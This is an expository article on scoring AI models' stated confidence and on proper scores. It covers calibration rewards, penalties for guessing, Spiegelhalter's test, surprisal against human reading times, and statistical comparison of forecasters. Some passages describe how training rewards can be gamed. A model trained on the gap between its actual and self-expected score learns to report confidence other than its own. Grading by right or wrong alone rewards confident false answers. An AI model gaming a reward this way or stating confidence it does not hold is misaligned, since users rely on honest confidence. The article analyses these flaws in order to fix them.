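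Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with reinforcement learning, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, so the collapse did not recur. But the Brier score was 0.24, no better than stating a confidence of 0.62 every time.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) keeps both kinds of training but gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates them completely by training the language model on correctness alone, while a small second network learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer is right. On five mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 63.8% accuracy, against 58.8% with separate rewards and 53.9% with the combined reward. Its ECE was also the lowest, at 0.096, against 0.139 and 0.105 respectively.

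The average loss of 9.9 points contradicts the finding that the combined reward barely reduces accuracy, but it exaggerates the loss because it weights all five tests equally, and four of them have 45 problems or fewer. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the largest test, which has 500 problems, and by 22.3 points on a test of 40. Weighting every problem equally brings the average loss down to about 3 points. He, He and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Across eight tests, accuracy with the combined reward was 0.8 points lower than with correctness-only training on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points higher on a 30-billion-parameter one. The loss seems to depend on the training set-up, so a developer should measure it rather than assume it is zero.

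The combined reward can also fail to change the stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run on a 14-billion-parameter model whose average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The settings were only lightly tuned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values a model produces. A model that almost always outputs 0.9 or higher rarely gives training a chance to reward a lower value.

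### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Most tests don't ask for a confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. A guess with a chance *c* of being right scores *c* points on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so under this grading a model should always guess.

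Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious model says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. Right-or-wrong grading gives the cautious model 60 and the guesser 64, despite the guesser's 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the test instructions state a confidence target *t*, and that each wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Their paper gives 2, which matches a target of two thirds.) For a model that is 60% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know", which scores 0. For a model that is 90% sure, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and saying "I don't know" have the same expected score. On the 100 questions, the cautious model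 still gets 60 points, but the guesser gets 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

This penalty is closely related to the combined reward. Multiplying all the points by 1 − *t* doesn't change any decision. A right answer then earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, so a model with confidence *q* should answer whenever the target is below *q*. Adding up its points over all targets from 0 to 1 gives *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. He and colleagues prove that twice this total equals correctness minus the Brier score. Training on the combined reward is therefore like taking the penalised test at every possible target, just as the Brier score adds up decision makers' losses at every threshold.

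A test with a single confidence target checks only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of it. Kalai and colleagues want the target stated in the instructions because otherwise each developer has to guess how much errors matter, and no single model can be best for every penalty. They also think special tests for false statements will change little while the best-known tests still reward guessing. In 2025 they checked ten of the best-known tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing false statements.

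He and colleagues applied penalties to eight existing tests and averaged the points over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Every model they trained scored below zero on the two tests of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero. The 30-billion-parameter model trained with the combined reward averaged −0.311 on SimpleQA-Verified, where it knew only about 9% of the answers.

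Stating a target in the question doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In earlier work by other researchers, models trained with penalties for different targets behaved the same at all of them. According to He and colleagues, much of this came from GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. If half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong, the division turns their advantages into +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so changing the penalty doesn't affect what the model learns. Without the division, and with rewards scaled to keep training stable, their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at the highest target, where its accuracy fell short of 90%.

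### Reporting accuracy with the Brier score

When a model forecasts outside events, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition depends only on the questions. When a model rates its own answers, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so the uncertainty term depends on the model too. Two models answering the same questions can therefore be forecasting different events, because each predicts whether its own answers are right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, and so does a model that is right 10% of the time and always says 0.1.

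The Brier score can be misleading by itself, as Damani and colleagues' results show for models trained on mathematics and tested on five datasets from other subjects. The third model in the table was first trained on 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.035 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.229 |
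| The same, after studying examples | 43.8% | 0.24 | 0.198 |

The third model has the best Brier score and the worst accuracy. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding one line to the instructions telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8% and left its Brier score almost unchanged at 0.25. The last column, the average reward from the repaired training objective, reflects both the problem and the improvement, rising from 0.198 to 0.248. But this reward combines accuracy and the Brier score, which users may value differently, so the two should also be reported separately.

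The Brier score is enough by itself to compare methods of estimating confidence if they all rate the same answers. Ni and colleagues had their small network and several other methods rate answers from the same trained model. The *c*(1 − *c*) part of the score is therefore the same for every method, so any difference in the average score comes only from the confidence.

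## Using the score as a measure of surprise

Information theorists call the log loss on a single event its surprisal, or Shannon surprise, after Claude Shannon. The surprisals of independent events add up, so two one-in-ten events have the same total surprisal as a single one-in-a-hundred event. Log loss resembles an amount of surprise in this way, but it doesn't always measure how surprised people are, because an event can be very improbable without surprising anyone.

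### Subtracting what the forecaster expected

Suppose a fair lottery sells 1,000 tickets. Whichever ticket wins had a probability of 0.001, so the log loss is 6.908 nats. This isn't surprising, because every possible result has the same loss. If an engineer gives a bridge a 99.9% chance of passing an inspection and it fails, the log loss is also 6.908, but the engineer expected a loss of only 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 6.908 = 0.008.

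The self-expected score is the score a forecaster would expect if their probabilities were correct. For a forecast of *p* on a yes/no question, it is the scoring rule's entropy at *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for the Brier score and Shannon entropy for log loss. Subtracting it from the actual score gives the excess, which is 0 for the lottery and 6.900 for the bridge. The excess can be negative. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the excess log loss is −0.220 if it happens and +1.978 if it doesn't, and these average to zero if 90% was right.

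The excess also depends on the wording of the question. Suppose the winning ticket belongs to the lottery organiser's brother. For "Which ticket will win?", the excess is 0. For "Will the organiser's brother win?", a yes has the same loss of 6.908 but an excess of 6.900, because the forecaster expected a no. The second question is reasonable to ask before the draw, but someone who chooses the question after the draw can make any winner look very surprising.

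### Spiegelhalter's test

The excess on one question is weak evidence about a forecaster, since even a good one sometimes has bad luck. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter published a test that adds up the excess Brier scores over many questions and compares the total with the variation expected from chance.

The excess on one question is (*p* − *y*)² − *p*(1 − *p*). Since *y* is either 0 or 1, *y*² equals *y*, and the expression simplifies to

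(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

If the forecast is right, *y* − *p* has an average of zero and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The excess therefore also averages zero, and its variance is (1 − 2*p*)²*p*(1 − *p*). If the questions are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the total excess by its standard deviation gives

*Z* = Σ(*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √[Σ(1 − 2*p*)²*p*(1 − *p*)].

This agrees with the formulas in the manual entry for *brier*, a command in the statistics program Stata. When the probabilities are right and there are many questions, *Z* roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A large positive *Z* means the scores were worse than the forecaster's own probabilities implied, which usually indicates overconfidence, while a large negative *Z* usually indicates underconfidence.

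| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Self-expected Brier score | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.250 | Undefined |
| C | 0.098 | 0.010 | +9.0 |
| D | 0.130 | 0.210 | −4.4 |

On the likely half, C's forecasts of 0.99 imply 49.5 events, but only 45 happened. Multiplying the shortfall of 4.5 by 0.98 gives an excess of 4.41, and the unlikely half adds the same amount. Dividing the total of 8.82 by its standard deviation, 0.975, gives 9.0. D's scores were much better than D had reason to expect. B can't be tested, because 1 − 2*p* is zero when *p* is 0.5, which makes both the top and bottom of the fraction zero. B's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, so, as with the lottery, no outcome can be worse than expected.

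The same construction works for other proper scores. For log loss, ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] replaces 1 − 2*p*. This leaves every *Z* in the running example unchanged, because each forecaster's forecasts are all equally far from 0.5, so the factor cancels.

*Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, a documentation page for the Python package calzone, reports a check on 10,000 simulated sets of 1,000 calibrated forecasts, in which the test wrongly rejected 4.9% of the sets at the 5% level. According to the same page, the test is weak at detecting a shift in the base rate. This is because 1 − 2*p* changes sign at 0.5, so errors in the same direction on opposite sides of 0.5 can cancel. Suppose A keeps forecasting 0.9 and 0.1, but the event now happens on all 50 questions in the likely half and on 10 of the 50 in the unlikely half. A's forecasts are ten points too low in both halves, yet the average Brier score is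 still 0.090 and *Z* is still 0.

Software packages also differ in which errors they report. Stata calculates the probability of a *Z* at least as high as the one observed, so it would flag C but give D a *p*-value close to 1. calzone counts extreme values in both directions, so it would flag both.

Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) object in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* that the test compares forecasters with an unrealistic standard, since no real forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. With enough questions, the test will reject almost anyone. A forecaster who says 0.89 and 0.11 where A says 0.9 and 0.1 would have a *Z* of −0.32 on the 100 questions and −3.2 on 10,000 questions with the same frequencies, but an average Brier score only 0.0001 worse than A's in both cases. Lai and colleagues also point out that the test assumes independent forecasts, although forecasters usually learn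 from earlier outcomes.

A large *Z* shows that the forecasts and the events don't match, but not which is at fault. Spiegelhalter used it to judge the forecasts. In *Predicating Predictivity*, Regan proposes trusting the forecasts and using *Z* to judge the events. Regan builds systems that detect computer cheating at chess, using a model that gives a probability to each move a human player of a certain strength might make. If the model is sound, an extreme *Z* over a series of moves would suggest that something other than a human of that strength chose them. This works only if the forecasts are already accurate, and Regan's model underestimates how often people play certain inferior moves. The post considers ways to correct that bias first but does not report a finished test.

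### Comparing forecasters with their own expectations

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a Metaculus Journal post by a staff member of the forecasting site, suggests using the self-expected Brier score to put a forecaster's actual score in context. A Brier score of 0.085 may reflect skill or easy questions. Someone who answers only easy questions will probably also have a low self-expected score, so the gap between the actual and self-expected scores seems to account for question difficulty.

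The author tested the idea in 1,000 simulated runs, each with 1,000 questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster in each run initially stated the true probabilities. The author then multiplied the log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 to make the forecaster underconfident or overconfident, and added random noise to the log odds to make the forecaster less accurate.

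Changes in confidence affected the self-expected score much more than the actual one. Noise mostly worsened the actual score. It also made the forecasts somewhat more extreme, which lowered the self-expected score, but this effect almost vanished when the noise was added to the probabilities instead of the log odds. Overconfidence and underconfidence caused the largest gap between the two scores on easy questions, while noise tended to cause the largest gap on hard ones.

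The two scores are therefore easiest to interpret when they differ. A high actual score with a low self-expected one indicates overconfidence, and the reverse indicates underconfidence. If both are high, the questions may be hard, or the forecaster may know very little about them and say so. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 on both scores, and therefore a perfect gap of zero. The author admits that forecasters could cheat the measure this way, but thinks those who are trying to do well are unlikely to.

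The flaw matters more if a developer trains a model on the gap. Suppose the model is trained to make its actual score as far below its self-expected score as possible. If it forecasts *p* for an event with a true chance of *q*, the expected gap is (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which is lowest when *p* is halfway between *q* and 0.5. A model whose estimate is 0.7 would therefore learn to report 0.6. If the developer instead rewards a gap close to zero, 0.5 does as well as the honest answer on every question. The self-expected score is useful for checking a forecaster who is rewarded on the ordinary score, but it is a poor basis for the reward itself.

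### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Neuroscientists have a practical reason to define surprise, because they want to know which kinds of unexpected events change brain activity and learning. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), by Modirshanechi and colleagues, compares ten measures from that literature. Some of them have several versions, depending on how they allow for the chance that the world has suddenly changed, which brings the total to 18 definitions. The review sorts them by what they measure:

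| Kind of surprise | What makes an event surprising | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with a prediction | It was improbable or far from the predicted value | Shannon surprise |
| Evidence of change | It fits the agent's starting belief better than its current one | Bayes factor surprise |
| Correction for confidence | It contradicts a belief that the agent held firmly | Confidence-corrected surprise |
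| Belief update | It changes what the agent believes | Bayesian surprise |

Log loss belongs to the first kind and ranks events in the same order as several other measures of that kind. The state prediction error is 1 minus the forecast probability of what happened, so it always gives the same ranking as log loss. Absolute error does too when the outcomes are categories. On a yes/no question, the Brier score is the square of the state prediction error, so it also gives the same ranking, but it may not with three or more outcomes. For numerical quantities, squared error gives the same ranking as log loss if every forecast is a normal distribution with the same spread.

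Log loss and the state prediction error rank single events in the same order, so that ranking is no reason to recommend one over the other. They may give different rankings of total surprise over many events, because log loss grows without limit as an event's probability falls, while the state prediction error never exceeds 1.

Log loss and evidence of change can rank outcomes differently. Suppose a weather forecaster in the middle of a long dry spell gives tomorrow a 2% chance of rain and a 2% chance of snow. The forecaster's starting belief, before the spell, gave rain 30% and snow 1%. Either event would have a log loss of 3.9 under the current forecast. But rain is 15 times as likely under the starting belief as under the current one, so rain would suggest that the dry spell has ended. Snow is only half as likely under the starting belief. The Bayes factor surprise is this ratio, 15 for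 rain and 0.5 for snow. It always ranks outcomes in the same order as log loss only if the starting belief made every outcome equally likely.

Confidence-corrected surprise compares the agent's current belief about the process behind the events with the belief that the new observation alone would support. It is larger when the current belief is firmer. The excess over the self-expected score also accounts for confidence, but only for how certain the forecast of this one outcome was.

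Belief update is the measure of surprise that differs most from log loss. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after the event, so an event that leaves those beliefs unchanged has a Bayesian surprise of zero, however improbable it was. For example, the winning number in a lottery has zero Bayesian surprise for an agent who is sure that the lottery is fair. Modirshanechi and colleagues suspect that the brain computes at least one measure of each kind, possibly in different ways and for different purposes.

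### The noisy television

The difference between improbable and informative events matters in curiosity-driven learning. Some researchers reward an artificial agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, to encourage it to explore. In the noisy-television problem, the agent finds a television showing random static. It can never predict the next picture, so it can collect the reward forever by watching.

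Two coins illustrate the problem. The agent knows that the first is fair and that the second lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, which it considers equally likely. It therefore forecasts a 0.5 chance of heads for each coin, and if both land heads, each forecast has a log loss of 0.693. Heads on the fair coin changes none of the agent's beliefs, but heads on the second raises its probability that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.9, a Bayesian surprise of 0.511 nats.

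As the tosses continue, the agent learns the second coin's bias, and its average log loss on that coin falls towards 0.325. On the fair coin it stays at 0.693. An agent that receives log loss as a reward will therefore come to prefer the fair coin, although it can learn nothing from tossing it. An agent that receives Bayesian surprise as a reward will prefer the second coin at first and stop preferring it once it has learned the bias.

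Subtracting the self-expected score removes the reward for watching the fair coin, because the excess there is always zero. But the excess is also zero on the first toss of the second coin, since the agent forecast 0.5 and expected a loss of 0.693. The excess therefore cannot separate noise, which contributes to the irreducible loss, from something the agent has yet to learn.

Calculating the belief update requires the agent's full set of beliefs about the process, which most language models do not state, as well as the outcome. A related measure, postdictive surprise, compares the agent's predictions for the next observation before and after the event. After one head, the forecast for the second coin rises from 0.5 to 0.82, a divergence of 0.263 nats, while the forecast for the fair coin stays the same. A developer who can ask a model for a new forecast after each outcome can estimate something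 close to the information gained, although the model may also change its forecast for bad reasons.

### Whose surprise the score measures

Every measure so far depends on someone's probabilities. If an event in the unlikely half of the running example happens, its log loss is 2.303 for A, 0.693 for B and 4.605 for C, and none of these is the surprise of the event itself. Similarly, a language model's log loss on a text measures how surprising the text is to the model, and human readers may have different expectations.

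For two decades, psychologists of language have tested surprisal theory, the theory that people take longer to read a word the less they expect it. To evaluate a language model against the theory, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length. They then add the model's surprisal for each word and measure how much the predictions improve. In earlier studies, models that were better at predicting the next word usually improved the reading-time predictions more.

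Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for newer models. They compared 17 models from three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used two sets of reading times, one from 181 people who read ten stories and the other from ten people whose eyes were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets, the smallest model improved predictions of reading times most, and each larger model did worse than the one before. The reading times predicted with the larger models were too short for names, nouns and adjectives, and too long for words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suggest that the larger models had learned so much from their training text that they could predict words that human readers could not.

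The amount of training matters as well as model size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) reports that most models of present-day size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and worse afterwards. Memorised test passages don't explain this decline, because *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found it even in models whose training text excluded those passages. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans.

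A recent explanation is that readers rely on much simpler statistics than large models do. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) calculated surprisal from counts of single words and short word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words and pairs matched the reading times of 470 people better than surprisal based on longer sequences. Among saved versions of ten language models, those whose surprisal was most similar to the surprisal from these simple counts also tended to fit reading times best. Michaelov and Levy argue that the eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, too soon for readers to combine it fully with everything before it. They don't claim that this explains all the effects of context on reading.

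Newer evidence shows that surprisal from larger models doesn't always predict reading times worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained Chinese models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. The table shows how much surprisal from models late in training improved the prediction of total reading time, measured as a gain in log-likelihood. The gains are comparable only within a row because the collections differ in size.

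| Reading material | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel, but a much smaller one was best for the news reports and encyclopaedia-style passages. Resemblance to simple word counts was linked to a better fit on those two materials, but it did not explain the novel's results well. These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so we can't tell from the table whether the gains on the novel would continue at larger sizes.

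Researchers can also train a model to assign high surprisal where people are surprised. In garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers slow down when they realize they have misread the structure. Ordinary language models assign extra surprisal at that point, but far too little to account for the delay. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that further training on such sentences brought the predicted delays much closer to human ones, including on sentences held back for testing. The training also improved the fit to ordinary reading times for every model size and collection, but it made the models somewhat worse at predicting text and judging grammar. A developer who wants to measure human surprise may therefore have to accept a worse log loss.

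### Token probabilities after post-training

Chatbots add a further complication because they are trained in two stages. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, with log loss as the score. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The base model's token probabilities estimate what a writer would put next, but after this post-training they show which token the model itself is likely to produce. A model that usually begins its replies politely may therefore give a very low probability to the blunt opening of an ordinary letter.

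*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions post-trained on human preferences. The post-trained versions predicted text worse on nine collections, including web pages, scientific papers, news and even conversations with chat assistants. Further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. On their own writing, though, the post-trained models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Their low surprisal on their own text is therefore weak evidence of how predictable people would find it.

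*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) measured how instruction tuning, a form of post-training, affects perplexity on two sets of texts with known human reading times. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss. On newspaper editorials, tuning raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 76 to 153, or about 0.70 nats of extra loss per word. Perplexity rose on both sets of texts for all five Llama 2 and Falcon models compared before and after tuning.

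Tuning improved the fit to human reading times for some models and worsened it for others. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, the tuned models fitted reading times less well than expected of base models with the same perplexity. Post-training made the models worse at predicting text without the closer match to human readers that usually accompanied higher perplexity among base models.

Reinforcement learning can also change the probability a model gives to its own earlier work. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that, as a model trained on reasoning problems, it gave steadily lower probability to the solutions it had written at the start, whether they were right or wrong. The drop reflects a change in the model, since the solutions themselves stayed the same.

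All these tests used models older than the current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. The cause remains as long as developers reward a model's answers rather than its predictions of other people's text. A base model is therefore a better choice for measuring how unusual a document is, preferably one whose surprisal has been checked against the relevant readers or writers. A post-trained model may still state good probabilities for events, because its developers can train those statements on a proper score, but that training does not make its token probabilities a good description of ordinary text.

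## Using the score as a measure of skill

An average score measures skill best when it compares two forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time. The difficulty of the questions then affects both, so the difference between their averages depends only on their forecasts and on luck. Timing matters because someone who forecasts an election a week after a rival has seen another week of polls. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus compared AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters this way. It counted only questions that both had answered, used the forecasts in place at one fixed moment, and hid each side's forecasts from the other.

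### How many questions a gap needs

The comparison should use the difference between the two scores on each question. In the running example, D's Brier score is 0.08 worse than A's when the likelier outcome occurs and 0.32 better when it doesn't. On average D's score is 0.04 worse, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.12 per question, so over 100 questions the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from 0.016 to 0.064. Separate intervals for the two averages overlap (0.043 to 0.137 for A and 0.106 to 0.154 for D), which makes the difference look doubtful. If A and D had answered different questions of the same kind, each would have needed five times as many questions to estimate the gap as precisely.

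The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests such gaps by resampling. It shifts the question-by-question differences so that they average zero, draws 10,000 random samples from them, and counts how often a sample's gap is at least as large as the observed one. This test can detect a forecaster who is only slightly better on every question.

A little algebra gives the number of questions needed. If two forecasters say *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference between their Brier scores is

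(*p*₁ − *y*)² − (*p*₂ − *y*)² = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*y*).

The two possible values of this difference are 2|*p*₁ − *p*₂| apart, so its standard deviation is at most |*p*₁ − *p*₂|. Over *N* independent questions, the average difference has a standard deviation due to luck of at most δ/√*N*, where δ is the typical distance between the two forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a bound of this form. Detecting a given average difference therefore takes fewer questions when the forecasters nearly agree, because luck affects their scores almost equally.

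The usual 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap when the gap is about 2.8 times its standard error. The table gives the number of questions needed for this, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Standard deviation of the difference per question | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 780 |
| 0.15 | 440 | 1,770 |
| 0.20 | 780 | 3,140 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for language models. When Turtel's team compared their Brier-trained model with the untrained one on 965 questions, the 95% interval for the gap was 0.012 to 0.031, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 per question. A test of 100 questions is therefore too small to establish a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between most models. Even in the running example, C's gap of 0.008 from A is only 1.5 standard errors, and establishing it would take about 350 questions. Spiegelhalter's test easily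 detected C's overconfidence on the same 100 questions, but it compares C's probabilities with the outcomes, not with another forecaster's probabilities.

These numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox, and a single outbreak could settle most of those questions at once. Metaculus proposes giving each question in a group of *N* logically related ones a reduced weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so three such questions count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. The standard error then uses the total weight instead of the number of questions. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly a matter of judgement, but treating all the questions as independent would overstate the evidence more.

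Daily forecasts raise a similar problem, since one surprise can spoil several forecasts whose periods overlap. Economists handle this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in score by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes several ways to estimate this standard error.

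Comparing many forecasters at once brings back the problem of luck. By September 2024, the Metaculus program with the best paired result against the professionals ranked 40th among the programs on the full set of questions. One reason was that it had given a 1% chance to a question about a music award that resolved yes. The professionals hadn't answered that question, so it didn't count in the paired comparison. None of the programs had beaten the professionals by a statistically significant margin. Metaculus planned to choose a team of the best programs using only questions the professionals hadn't answered, then compare that team with the professionals once, on the remaining questions.

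### When two proper scores disagree

Asking more questions doesn't settle every ranking. C and D make different kinds of mistake, so C would stay ahead of D on the Brier score and behind on log loss however many questions they answered. A Murphy diagram shows this by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every decision threshold. The table takes a few thresholds from such a diagram and lists the extra loss for people with each threshold if they follow B, C or D instead of A.

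| Decision threshold | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

D is never worse than B and is better at some thresholds, so D beats B under every strictly proper score. C is better than D at some thresholds and worse at others, so their order depends on how a score weights the thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends the diagram because it covers all proper scores at once. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, the comparison doesn't require choosing a score.

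The choice of score can also change rankings of real forecasters. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their ranks on the Brier score and on log loss was only 0.15. The forecaster who came third on the Brier score came last on log loss because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Another forecaster came sixth on the Brier score but first on a score that emphasises high probabilities. With only 21 questions, these rankings are weak evidence of lasting skill, but the differences between them refute the older view that the choice among proper scores hardly matters. Merkle and Steyvers also published artificial forecasts that mimic the real ones. A Murphy diagram of these in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that one forecaster has the lowest loss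 over a wide range of thresholds, while four others each have the lowest loss at some other thresholds.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one event whose true chance is 0.7. One forecaster says 0.9 and another says 0.51. The second has the better expected Brier score because 0.51 is slightly closer to 0.7 (0.19² is less than 0.2²). The first has the better expected spherical score, which gives more weight to decision thresholds near 0.5. The spherical score therefore penalises the second forecaster more heavily, because that forecaster's error misleads people with thresholds between 0.51 and 0.7.

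If the two scores rank the forecasters differently, it is usually useful to say which decisions each forecaster serves better. An analyst who must name one winner should choose the score before seeing the results, since it is often possible to find a score that favours a preferred forecaster.

### Skill scores

A skill score compares a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast:

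skill score = 1 − forecaster's average score / reference forecast's average score.

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who does as well as the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The most common reference is the base rate, which in the running example has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693.

| Forecaster | Brier skill score | Log loss skill score |
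|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.36 |

With this reference, the Brier skill score equals resolution minus calibration error, divided by the uncertainty term. For A, that is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Nobody could do better than A without information that would change the chances themselves, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that A knows 64% of what there is to know.

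Dividing by the reference doesn't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it divides all their scores by the same number. If the base rate comes from earlier records, the reference is a constant and the skill score is as proper as the original score. If the base rate comes from the sample being scored, the reference depends on the outcomes, and forecasters can have an incentive to report probabilities that differ from what they believe.

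Suppose a forecaster with ten questions knows that exactly one of the first nine events will happen and thinks the tenth has a 50% chance. If the tenth happens, the sample base rate is 0.2 and the reference scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it doesn't, the base rate is 0.1 and the reference scores 0.09. An error of the same size on the tenth question lowers the skill score almost twice as much when the event doesn't happen, because the error is divided by a smaller reference score. The forecaster maximises the expected skill score by reporting 0.36 instead of 0.5. With 1,000 questions and about the same base rate, the best report is 0.498.

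When the test set is small, the reference needs to be fixed in advance. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it also works, because a forecaster cannot affect the amount subtracted.

### Why a proper score has no natural zero for skill

Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008) that a wide class of scores cannot be both proper and equitable. Meteorologists call a score *equitable* if all uninformed forecasts have the same expected score, which seems a reasonable requirement. The Brier score doesn't meet it. At a base rate of 0.5, someone who always says 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.29, while someone who always says 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, although neither knows more than the other about individual questions.

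Let *S*₁(*p*) be the score for a forecast of *p* when the event happens and *S*₀(*p*) the score when it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is *q* expects

(1 − *q*)*S*₀(*p*) + *q* *S*₁(*p*).

If the score is proper, this is lowest at *p* = *q*, so its slope there must be zero. Writing *S*₀′ and *S*₁′ for the slopes of the two functions, this requires

*S*₀′(*p*)/*S*₁′(*p*) = −*p*/(1 − *p*)

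for every *p*. Now let *b* be the base rate. Someone who always says *p* gets a long-run average of (1 − *b*)*S*₀(*p*) + *b* *S*₁(*p*). If the score is equitable, this average is the same for every *p*, so its slope is zero everywhere and

*S*₀′(*p*)/*S*₁′(*p*) = −*b*/(1 − *b*).

The ratio has to change with *p* in the first equation and stay constant in the second, so no score can satisfy both.

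A strictly proper score cannot be equitable. Equitability requires all constant forecasts to have the same expected score. But the base rate is the honest forecast for someone who knows only the base rate, so a strictly proper score must give it a better expected score than any other constant forecast.

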